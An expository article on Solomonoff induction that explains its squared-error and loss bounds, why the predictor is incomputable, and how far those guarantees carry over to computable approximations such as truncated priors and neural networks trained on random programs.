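# The incomputability of Solomonoff induction and whether its loss bounds survive approximation

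## Solomonoff's predictor and where its loss bound comes from

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence continues. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far and averages what they would output next, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed it around 1960, and algorithmic information theory, the field that measures information by the length of programs, began with this idea. If any computable process generates the sequence, the expected total squared error of the predictions stays finite even over an infinite run, with a bound that depends only on how complex the process is.

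However, no algorithm can compute these predictions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, therefore treat the method as an idealisation of learning with unlimited computing power. A real machine can at best approximate it, and the loss bound is a theorem about the ideal method. Whether the bound also holds for an approximation depends on which features of the ideal the proof uses, so it helps to go through the proof step by step.

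A source emits bits one at a time. Before each bit, the predictor uses all the earlier bits to assign probabilities to 0 and 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, regression and concept learning can all be rephrased as sequence prediction. The source is called the environment, written μ, and is a probability distribution over infinite sequences, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. A fair coin is one environment, and another is the distribution that gives probability 1 to the binary expansion of π. The predictor has no access to μ. The theory assumes only that μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate μ(x) to any desired precision.

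### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealised computer, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other when its input includes a description of that machine, and a program is a finite string of bits on its input tape. The monotone machine is the convenient kind for prediction. It reads its input once, from left to right, and writes output bits one after another without erasing any. It need not halt, so a program may print the digits of π forever.

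The Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ. A program is self-delimiting if its own bits determine where the machine stops reading, so no such program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−length) for all such programs therefore add up to at most 1, and they can serve as probabilities. K is very small for a fair coin but more than 3,000 bits for a coin whose bias runs to a thousand patternless decimal digits, because the program has to contain those digits.

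Now fill the input tape of a universal monotone machine with fair coin flips. A particular program p of |p| bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−|p|). The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if dropping its last bit leaves a program whose output no longer begins with x. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds this condition to prevent double counting. A program that reads ten bits and then prints 010101… forever contributes 1/1,024 to M(x) for each x that its output begins with, while a thirty-bit program with the same output contributes about a billionth. The predicted probability that the bit a follows the string x is M(xa)/M(x).

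M is a semimeasure. In a probability distribution, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, but in a semimeasure they can add up to less. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x) because some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they go on computing without output. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, needed for the class of predictors to contain a universal member. Solomonoff rescaled the values of the two continuations so that they add up properly. The guarantee holds with or without this rescaling, though with different constants.

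In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff based prior probabilities on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine, but he acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework around 1970, Solomonoff published the convergence theorem in 1978, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to larger alphabets and general losses.

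### Dominance

Suppose the shortest program for μ has K(μ) bits. Coin flips put that program at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−K(μ)). Whenever they do, the machine uses the remaining flips as its source of randomness and outputs a sequence distributed according to μ. That one program therefore already secures for M a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives to any string:

M(x) ≥ w_μ · μ(x) for every string x, where w_μ is about 2^(−K(μ)).

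This property is dominance, and w_μ is the prior weight of μ. The term "weight" comes from Levin's equivalent construction, a mixture that sums all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, each multiplied by a weight 2^(−K(ν)). A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approach it from below with estimates that never decrease. The mixture has dominance because w_μ·μ(x) is one of its terms and the others are nonnegative. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) explains how the mixture and the coin-flip definition agree up to a constant factor.

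The definition uses the same fraction w_μ for every string, however long. For a string of a billion fair coin flips, μ(x) is 2^(−1,000,000,000), and M(x) is still at least w_μ times that.

That constant factor depends on the choice of universal machine, so the loss bound, though finite for every machine, is useful only for sensible ones. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translating program, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that program can be. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) considers 100 a reasonable size for such a constant, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. With an additive constant of 2^30 bits, the bound would allow hundreds of millions of errors on even the simplest sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

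### From dominance to squared error

The bound takes little algebra to derive in the deterministic case, where μ generates one fixed sequence. The probability M gives the first n bits is the product of its n successive predictions for the true bits. Each factor is at most 1, and by dominance the product never falls below the positive number w_μ, so the factors must approach 1. M's predictions therefore become nearly certain and correct. If p is M's probability for the true next bit, then 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the values of 1 − p add up to at most K(μ)·ln 2 over the infinite sequence. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the bound as k ln 2 plus a constant for a sequence with a description of k bits.

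When μ is itself random, nobody can predict every bit, and the fair comparison is between M's probabilities and those of μ. Divide the dominance inequality through and take logarithms: for every string x, ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w_μ). The average of the left side over strings of length n drawn from μ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ to M,

D = E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ ln(1/w_μ) ≈ K(μ)·ln 2.

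The divergence is the expected logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under μ than under M. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

The probability of a string is a product of conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and D splits into one expected divergence for each prediction. No term is negative, even though M is a semimeasure, because missing probability can only raise the divergence. The terms over an infinite sequence therefore sum to at most K(μ)·ln 2 nats.

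At each step, the sum over possible symbols of the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities is at most the divergence at that step. The expected cumulative squared error is therefore at most D, and so at most about K(μ)·ln 2. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem bounds the error on only one of the two bit values, which halves the bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov write this halved bound as k ln √2 plus a constant. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure divergence in bits, so in their notation the squared error is at most ln 2 times D.

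A finite total limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong. For an environment with a 100-bit description, D is at most about 69 nats, so the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most 69/0.01, or roughly 6,900, over an infinite sequence. The theorem does not restrict when those misses occur. Solomonoff describes a related question-answering system that has become reliable on algebra and is then given linguistics questions. Its errors jump, but the bound still holds because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description, and therefore a larger bound, than one that covers algebra alone.

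### From squared error to loss

People usually predict in order to decide something, and a small error in a probability can change the decision. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, uses the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice once the probability of rain exceeds one eighth. If the true probability is 0.12 and the predictor estimates 0.13, the umbrella is chosen when the sunglasses would be better. This raises the expected loss only from 0.12 to 0.124, because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold.

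The loss bound makes this observation general. Let each loss lie between 0 and 1, and let the actions have no influence on the sequence. One predictor chooses the action with the smallest expected loss according to M. The informed predictor does the same with μ itself, and L is its total expected loss. The theorem, which Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, is

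excess loss of the M-based predictor ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D).

The hard part of the proof is showing that, at each step and for any positive number A, the expected loss of the M-based predictor is at most (1 + A) times the informed loss plus (2 + 1/A) times the divergence. Summing over the steps bounds the excess loss by A·L + (2 + 1/A)·D. Decreasing A makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest at A = √(D/L), which yields the theorem.

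For the 100-bit environment, D is at most about 69.3 nats, ignoring additive constants. If the environment is deterministic and each wrong bit adds 1 to the loss, the informed predictor loses nothing and Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 2D, or about 139, errors. If the environment is noisy, the bound on the extra loss grows with L, but more slowly than L does.

| Loss of the informed predictor (L) | Excess loss at most about | Excess as a share of L |
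|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 1,000 | 665 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 5,404 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 52,794 | 0.5% |

This calculation doesn't use the length of the sequence. An earlier bound by Merhav and Feder, √(2nD), grows with the number of predictions n. If the informed loss of 1,000 were spread over a million predictions, their bound would allow an excess of about 11,800, while Hutter's would allow 665.

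For deterministic sequences, the bound of 139 errors can be lowered to 100. When the predictor guesses the bit that M favours and is wrong, M gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability M assigns to the string so far at least halves. That probability starts at no more than 1 and, by dominance, never drops below 2^(−100), so the predictor can make at most 100 errors. No other method could guarantee many fewer, since any fixed guessing rule gets all of the first 100 bits wrong on one of the 2^100 possible strings.

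These bounds hold in expectation under μ, so the loss on an unlucky run can exceed them. The exception is logarithmic loss, defined as −ln of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. For this loss, the bound on excess loss holds for each individual sequence because it follows directly from taking logarithms of the dominance inequality, as Sterkenburg points out for mixtures in general.

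The proof uses very little of M's construction. The inequalities that relate loss and squared error to divergence also hold for other predictors. Hutter remarks that the error-counting version holds for any semimeasure, and that only the limit on D requires dominance. Solomonoff likewise says that the truth of his convergence theorem "hinges" on dominance. Short programs matter only because they determine the size of w_μ, and Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds anything to dominance in explaining why the predictor works.

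Solomonoff also gives a version of the theorem for normalised predictors that do not fully dominate μ. If the predictor assigns every string of length n at least a fraction α(n) of the probability μ assigns it, the total squared error over the first n symbols is at most −½ ln α(n). This bound is constant if α(n) is constant, and grows logarithmically with n if α(n) shrinks like 1/n. A computable predictor would have the full guarantee if, for each computable environment, it could keep α(n) above some positive constant at every length.

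## How far from computable the predictor is

No computable predictor has such a constant for every computable environment. For any candidate, a short program can generate a sequence that the candidate predicts badly. The program runs the predictor on the bits so far, prints whichever next bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and repeats. Each bit of the output, called the predictor's diagonal sequence, had a predicted probability of at most one half, so the predictor gives the first t bits together a probability of at most 2^(−t). The sequence is computable, and the environment that generates it gives those t bits a probability of 1, so the fraction α(t) falls at least as fast as 2^(−t).

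M does keep a constant fraction for every computable environment, so M cannot be computable. The proof that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give takes only a few lines. Suppose M were computable. Its predictions M(xa)/M(x) would then be computable too, and so would its diagonal sequence z. Let μ be the environment that outputs z with certainty. By the construction of z and by dominance, every t would satisfy

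2^(−t) ≥ M(first t bits of z) ≥ w_μ.

The left side shrinks to zero as t grows, while w_μ is a fixed positive number, so this is impossible. For example, if a 1,000-bit program computed M, a program of perhaps 1,100 bits could print the diagonal sequence. Dominance would then keep M at or above roughly 2^(−1,100) on every prefix of that sequence, but the construction would push M below that value after about 1,100 bits.

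A program that calculates predictions only to finite precision can't always determine which of two nearly equal probabilities is smaller, but estimates accurate to within 0.01 are good enough. The bit with the lower estimate then has a true predicted probability of at most 0.51, and 0.51^t also shrinks to zero as t grows.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument of this kind in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's main paper. He aimed it at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought to define by formal rules how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Solomonoff adapted Carnap's question to ask how strongly a sequence confirms that a given symbol comes next, so the argument also applies to his theory.

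In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs Putnam's argument against Carnap. Putnam set two conditions for an adequate inductive method. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability of the next instance must eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, it must always be possible to calculate some number of further confirming observations that would bring the probability above one half, which is a weak form of computability. Putnam proved that no function of Carnap's kind meets both conditions, and concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist.

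Carnap answered that he wanted to cover only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. Putnam's example was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider it. Solomonoff can't use that defence, because his guarantee covers every computable pattern, including this one.

Putnam believed that scientists already had a method that meets both conditions, which is to go down the list of proposed hypotheses and predict with the first one that fits all the data. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that the same problem arises for the list, because no program can generate a complete list of computable hypotheses. The method is therefore incomputable unless its list is incomplete, in which case it will miss some patterns, just like Carnap's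 functions.

Solomonoff's predictor meets the first condition but not the second. Its construction resembles a standard one in the theory of computable functions. Suppose one program could compute every function in a list f₁, f₂, … of all computable functions that are defined for every number. Then f_n(n) + 1 would be another such function, yet it would differ from every function in the list. If the list may include functions that are undefined for some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because f_n(n) + 1 may also be undefined. Levin's lower semicomputable semimeasures similarly allow for machines that stop producing output. M is a member of this larger class that dominates all the others.

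### Levels of computability

For a computable function, a program can reach any desired precision and halt. For a lower semicomputable function, a program can only produce estimates that rise towards the true value, so each estimate is a lower bound, but one doesn't know how far below the value it is. For a limit computable function, the estimates also converge, but they may move up and down. One can stop such a program at any time and read off its current estimate, without knowing how far off it is.

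These are the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-or-no questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them. Leike and Hutter place a function f in the hierarchy by classifying the question of whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q.

A question is Σ1 if a finite search can confirm a yes answer, and Π1 if a finite search can confirm a no answer. Whether a program halts is Σ1, because one can run it and wait for it to halt. If both searches exist, the question is decidable, or Δ1, because one can run them side by side until one succeeds. Computable functions lead to Δ1 questions and lower semicomputable functions to Σ1 questions.

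The second level has one more alternation between "for every" and "there is". Whether a program prints forever is a Π2 question, because it asks whether, for every number n, there is a moment by which the program has printed n symbols. Σ2 questions start with "there is", as in whether there is a number of symbols that the program never exceeds. Questions that can be stated both ways are Δ2, and they correspond to the limit computable functions. An ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above this level. To do so, it would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter require any theoretical ideal of learning to be at least limit computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it in practice.

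### Approaching M from below

M is lower semicomputable. An algorithm can approximate M(x) in stages. At stage k, it runs every program of up to k bits for k steps and adds up 2^(−|p|) over each minimal program p that has printed x by then. Later stages include more programs and give each of them more time, so the estimate can't fall. Every minimal program that prints x enters the sum at some stage, so the estimates converge to M(x).

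The difficulty comes from programs that have not yet printed x. Suppose that after a trillion steps a ten-bit program has printed the first half of x and then stopped printing. It may finish x at some later step, which would add 1/1,024 to the sum, or it may run forever without printing another symbol. The algorithm can exclude a program once its output departs from x, and the total weight of the excluded programs gives an upper limit on M(x). But this limit never converges to M(x), because some programs stop printing for good before they finish x, and the algorithm has no basis for excluding them. No better method could solve the problem in general, because an algorithm that could eventually certify its error as smaller than any given margin would compute M, and the diagonal argument rules that out.

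### Why predictions are harder than probabilities

A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The parallel algorithm approaches both numbers from below, but their ratio can rise or fall along the way. Suppose the current estimates are 6/1,024 for M(x1) and 10/1,024 for M(x), which puts the probability of a 1 at 60%. If an eight-bit program then prints x followed by a 0, it adds 4/1,024 to the estimate for M(x) alone, and the prediction drops to 6/14, or 43%. If another eight-bit program then prints x followed by a 1, it adds 4/1,024 to both estimates, and the prediction climbs to 10/18, or 56%. Because M(x) is never zero, the ratio still converges, so predictions are limit computable.

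Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm can approach the predictions from below, but their proof relies on an earlier theorem about sequences in which every bit appears twice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the theorem uses a different definition of M, and they think it holds for some universal semimeasures but not for all. Sterkenburg gave a shorter proof that doesn't need the theorem and uses only the fact that Solomonoff's predictor converges to the right answer on every computable sequence.

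Suppose, for contradiction, that an algorithm could approach every prediction from below. Use it to build a sequence in the following way.

1. Consider the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, and approximate from below, in parallel, the predicted probability that another 1 follows each of them. An endless run of 1s is computable, so these predictions converge to 1, and at some point an estimate must exceed one half. Since the estimates never fall, the true prediction exceeds one half too.
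2. Write down the string where this happened, followed by a 0.
3. Append 1s again until the search finds another place where the predicted probability of a 1 exceeds one half, and write another 0 there. The search must succeed, because what stands on the page so far, followed by endless 1s, is also a computable sequence.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable and the probability the predictor gives to the correct next bit should approach one. Yet the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half before each of the infinitely many 0s. This contradiction shows that no such algorithm exists.

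The construction only needs confirmation that a prediction exceeds one half, which Putnam's weak form of computability supplies. Sterkenburg traces the proof to Putnam's construction. The proof fails if the estimates can fall again, because an estimate above one half would then not confirm that the program should write the 0. Algorithms also cannot approach the predictions from above. Given no data, the predicted probability of a string x is M(x), which algorithms can approach from below, so approaching it from above as well would make M computable.

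More computing time never moves the estimate of M(x) further from its true value, but it can make a prediction worse. No computable rule can determine when a prediction has come close enough, since such a rule would make the predictor computable.

Sterkenburg shows that no limit computable predictor is best among all limit computable predictors. For any candidate, the diagonal construction produces a limit computable sequence on which the candidate never converges. The same is true at every higher level of the hierarchy. This weakens the claim that Solomonoff's predictor is the best method at its own level of computability. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and is one itself, but people predict with its ratios, which are only limit computable.

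Sterkenburg also asks why we shouldn't simply average over all computable environments if we have to give up computability anyway. That mixture is a true probability distribution and converges on the same sources. One argument for M is the parallel algorithm. M requires only a list of all monotone machines, which a program can produce. No program can list exactly the computable environments, because it would have to leave out every machine that eventually stops producing output.

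### Four versions of the prior

There are two ways to turn M into a probability distribution. Solomonoff's rescaling, or normalisation, keeps the programs that stop producing output. The other approach removes them by summing M over all continuations of x that are n symbols longer and letting n grow without limit. A program that stops after a hundred symbols contributes nothing once the strings are longer than that, so only programs with endless output remain. The result, called the measure mixture, still has a total probability below 1, but multiplying by a constant corrects that.

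Leike and Hutter place all four versions in the hierarchy:

| Version of the prior | Probability of a whole string | Prediction given the string so far |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable (Σ1), not computable | Limit computable (Δ2), neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Normalised M | Limit computable (Δ2), neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Limit computable (Δ2), neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Measure mixture | Π2, not limit computable* | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* |
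| Normalised measure mixture | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* |

\* Leike and Hutter prove the negative part only for certain universal machines.

A Δ3 function is one that a computer with a halting oracle could approximate in the limit.

Normalising M moves the probabilities of whole strings one level further from computable. M can be approximated from below, but normalised M is only limit computable, because each of its probabilities is built from ratios. Suppose an algorithm could approximate these probabilities from below. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1, so once the estimates totalled 0.99, none could be more than 0.01 too low. Normalised M would then be computable, which the diagonal argument also rules out. Normalisation leaves predictions at the same level, because they were already only limit computable. Normalised M also keeps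 M's dominance, because it is never smaller than M.

The measure mixture depends on whether programs print forever, which is a Π2 question, although it looks like the cleaner solution. Leike and Hutter use this dependence to build a universal machine for which the mixture is not even limit computable. They start with a set A of numbers that is Π2 but not Δ2. For each n, they write a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs an endless series of checks, printing another 0 after each success. If n is in A, every check succeeds and the program prints forever. Otherwise, it gets stuck on some check and prints nothing more.

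The new machine runs this program when its input starts with n + 1 ones and a zero, which takes n + 2 bits. When the input starts with 00, the machine passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. When it starts with 01, it does the same but flips every bit of the output. Together, these last two cases contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones followed by a zero and to the string of n + 1 zeros followed by a one. The measure mixture therefore gives the two strings the same probability if n is not in A, and makes the first more probable by 2^(−(n+2)) if n is in A.

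If the measure mixture were limit computable, the estimated difference between the two probabilities would eventually settle near 0 or near 2^(−(n+2)), and membership in A would be limit computable, but A was chosen so that it isn't. The argument doesn't apply to M, because M counts the program as soon as it has printed the first string, whatever happens afterwards. Leike and Hutter's proof depends on this purpose-built machine, so it leaves open whether the measure mixture of a more natural machine is limit computable.

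*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that plans with a universal mixture over environments, is not limit computable in its standard form. This is partly because determining whether two actions have exactly the same value is harder than estimating either value. Versions that accept any action whose value is within ε of the best are limit computable, provided they also count rewards from histories that later break off.

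## What happens to the bound when the predictor is approximated

A real predictor must replace M with something computable, and whether the loss bound still holds depends on the kind of approximation. The substitute might give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. It might be M's own calculation, cut off after a limited time. Or it might be close to M only on average, with large errors possible on rare sequences.

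### Keeping a fixed fraction of M

Suppose a predictor ρ gives every string at least c times M's probability, where c is a positive constant. Since M dominates μ with constant w_μ, ρ dominates μ with constant c·w_μ, and the rest of the proof stays the same. The bound on the divergence D rises by a total of ln(1/c) over the whole infinite sequence. If c is 1/1,000, the increase is 6.9 nats, which raises the bound for a 100-bit environment from about 69 nats to about 76.

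The bound would survive an approximation of this kind, but no computable predictor provides one. Such a predictor would dominate every computable environment, which the diagonal argument rules out. On a computable predictor's diagonal sequence, the extra loss grows in the long run by at least 0.69 nats per bit.

### Stopping the calculation

Running all programs in parallel yields estimates that rise towards M(x), so one can approximate M(x) by stopping at some point and using the current estimate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) define a computable version of the prior by limiting the programs' length, running time and output length. As all three limits grow, the value for any given string x rises to M(x). A predictor could also relax the limits as data arrive, for instance by doubling the time limit before each new bit.

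However, any program that determines when to stop makes the whole predictor computable, so the predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence. Solomonoff (2009) points out in *Algorithmic Probability* that the error in probability on this sequence is at least one half at every bit. The squared error, summed over the two bit values, is therefore at least one half per bit.

Suppose the diagonal sequence has a 600-bit program, most of which describes the predictor and its stopping rule. Ignoring additive constants, M's total squared error on that sequence is at most 600·ln 2, or about 416. The stopped version passes this total after 832 bits, and its error keeps growing. Letting the approximation run longer before stopping changes the sequence on which the predictor fails, but such a sequence always exists.

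Sterkenburg turns this into an objection to limit computability as a standard for predictors. Anyone who uses a limit computable predictor must decide when to accept its current estimate as the forecast. If a computable procedure makes that decision, the resulting predictor isn't universal, and if no computable procedure makes it, the method is out of practical reach. Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal be at least limit computable is therefore weaker than it looks.

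Some guarantees survive when the approximation is stopped. A computable mixture keeps the full bound for each environment it dominates, and predictors that penalize running time use this property.

### Being close on average

Li and Teng study predictors that are close to the ideal on average. Their ideal is ξ, a mixture of computable environments only, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). It differs slightly from M but, like M, dominates each of these environments.

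The approximation gap η is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ξ to the predictor ρ, in bits. To see what it measures, pick an environment at random according to its prior weight and let it generate a sequence. η is the average number of bits by which ρ's logarithmic loss on such sequences exceeds that of ξ. Li and Teng prove that in every environment μ in the mixture

total squared error of ρ ≤ 1.10 · (log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ).

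The first term has the same form as the bound for the exact predictor. The second term appears because η is an average. An environment with a weight of one in a million supplies only a millionth of the sequences in that average, so ρ's loss there can reach a million times η while the average stays at η.

The proof makes this precise by labelling sequences. Each sequence drawn from ξ receives a label with probability equal to the posterior probability that μ generated it. The labelled sequences make up a share w_μ of the total and are distributed according to μ. Sequences drawn from ρ receive labels by the same rule. The divergence η splits into nonnegative parts, one of which is w_μ times the divergence between the two sets of labelled sequences, so the divergence between those sets is at most η/w_μ. Going from ρ's labelled sequences to all of its sequences adds a further amount, which depends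 on how rarely ρ's sequences receive the label and accounts for the logarithmic term.

If an environment has weight w_μ = 2^(−20), about one in a million, and the gap η is only 0.001 bits, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about 14. For the approximation, η/w_μ is about 1,049, and the bound rises to about 1,172.

**The rare-prefix construction.** This example shows that the large term can actually occur. Let μ generate one fixed sequence z, and let y be a prefix of z to which the mixture ξ gives a small probability q. Let ρ agree with ξ everywhere except on the N bits of z after y, where it predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability. Changing one prediction this way adds at most one bit of divergence, and a sequence drawn from ξ reaches each changed prediction with probability at most q. All N changes together therefore add at most qN bits of divergence, so a gap of η allows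 N = η/q changes, rounded down. In environment μ, however, the sequence reaches every changed prediction with certainty, and each one adds one half to the squared error.

If q is close to w_μ, then N is 1,048 in the numerical example and the error reaches about 524. The predictor matches the ideal until it sees one rare opening sequence, and then does no better than chance for about a thousand bits.

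This works only if the opening is nearly as improbable as the environment itself, which isn't true of every sequence. Li and Teng find infinitely many suitable sequences. For each m, they consider the strings made of m ones, a zero and m further bits. There are 2^m of these, so at least one has no description shorter than m bits. The environment prints that string and then zeros forever. Almost all of its complexity lies in the opening, so the mixture's probability for the opening is within a constant factor of the environment's weight. For these environments, the worst error among approximations with gap η is of order K(μ) + η·2^K(μ), which matches the upper limit up to a constant.

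**Averaging over environments.** This construction uses a different bad predictor for each environment. A single predictor can't be this bad in many environments at once, because its excess squared error, averaged over the prior, is at most η·ln 2, or about 0.0007 for η = 0.001. The example fits within this limit because an error of 524 in an environment with a weight of 2^(−20) adds about 0.0005 to the average.

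The average result follows from an identity for squared distance. After any string, ξ's prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, which minimizes the weighted mean squared distance to them. For any other prediction, that mean is larger by exactly the prediction's squared distance from ξ's. Averaging the single-environment limit would not give a finite bound, because each environment contributes w_μ · η/w_μ = η and there are infinitely many environments.

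**Testing with different weights.** People rarely care about environments in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)). Li and Teng therefore let a second prior choose the test environments, on condition that no environment's weight rises by more than a factor C. Compared with the ideal mixture for the test prior, the average excess squared error is at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C·η))².

| Largest factor by which a weight rises (C) | Limit on average excess for η = 0.001 |
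|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 2^20 | 941 |

The last row covers a test that uses only the single environment from the earlier example, and its limit of 941 improves on 1,172.

The same formula applies when the test prior comes from a different universal machine. If the two machines' program lengths differ by at most k bits, C can be as large as 4^k. At 100 bits, which Hutter considers a reasonable size for such constants, C could reach about 10^60, and the formula would give no useful bound unless η were correspondingly tiny. The choice of machine matters much more for an approximation than for the exact predictor, where 100 extra bits add only about 69 to the bound on squared error.

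Two remedies follow from the theory. Designers can give an important family of environments more weight in training. If the family gets a tenth of the total weight, C is 10 for tests within the family, and the limit at the same η is about 2.6. Designers can also train on a power p of the logarithmic loss, which penalises rare large losses more heavily. The term η/w_μ then shrinks to its p-th root, with η measured in the new loss, but the guarantee gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

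### No finite gap over an infinite sequence

We can infer from Li and Teng's upper limit and the diagonal argument that no computable predictor can have a finite gap η to the universal mixture over an infinite sequence. If one did, its total squared error would be finite in every computable environment. But its diagonal sequence is a computable environment, and there its squared error grows by at least one half with every bit. The guarantees therefore help real predictors only up to a fixed length n, with η measured over strings of that length.

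The gap may grow very slowly, though. If the diagonal sequence has prior weight w, the same reasoning gives a gap of at least w·(0.63n − log₂(1/w)) bits after n symbols. For w = 2^(−100), this lower bound grows by about 5 × 10^(−31) bits per symbol, which would be negligible over any practical length.

For any fixed length n and any margin of error, a computer can store a finite table of probabilities that matches the mixture to within that margin. But no algorithm can produce such a table for every length and margin, because the mixture would then be computable.

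### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction by predicting the outputs of random programs. The programs were written in a universal language with seven instructions and ran for up to 1,000 steps, and their outputs were up to 256 symbols long. They proved that the distribution of the training data approaches M as the limits on the programs and the number of samples grow. In that limit, a network would predict as a normalised M does if it could represent that predictor and training reached the lowest possible loss. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal.

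Larger networks did better, and all of them beat a loose baseline calculated from the lengths of the generating programs. These results don't measure the gap η, because nobody can calculate M's predictions for comparison. A second experiment used sources in which the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. An exact Bayesian predictor is computable for these sources. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest Transformer (the design behind large language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design with a running memory) matched the exact predictor. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers predicted poorly and the LSTMs did better.

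This fits the restriction to a fixed horizon. Li and Teng's analysis of training likewise assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, and they leave longer test sequences as an open problem. At a fixed length, the average excess error is at most the sum of three terms, which reflect what the network can't represent, what training fails to optimise, and the limited number of training sequences. The last term shrinks exponentially as that number grows. They state this result for squared error because the expected divergence can be infinite if a trained network gives probability zero to something that didn't occur in its training data.

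In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) expected an approximation gap to persist, because networks have bounded context and no data set covers the outputs of all programs. They divide a network's loss in environment μ into the unavoidable randomness of μ, the divergence from μ to M, and the divergence from M to the network. The last term averages over sequences drawn from M, whereas the loss in μ depends on sequences drawn from μ. Li and Teng's construction shows that the two averages can differ by a factor of order 1/w_μ, so a small gap in training doesn't ensure a small loss in a rare environment.

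### Approximations that never agree

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine by arguing that the priors of different machines converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. They usually answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by appealing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

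The convergence theorem requires the two priors to assign probability zero to the same events. Solomonoff priors satisfy this because each dominates the other. But a computable probability distribution assigns probability zero to its own infinite diagonal sequence, and another computable distribution may assign that sequence positive probability.

Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, so that the sequence of all zeros is a diagonal sequence for it. A second predictor gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to endless zeros. After ten zeros, the second gives another zero a probability of 99.95%, while the first still gives it 50%, and further zeros never close the gap. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive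 probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

Accepting only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero would mean that they all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance. That would conflict with the aim of Solomonoff induction, which was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

An anonymous referee suggested another solution, in which a person holds the incomputable prior and uses approximations only to calculate and report it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that any physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute.

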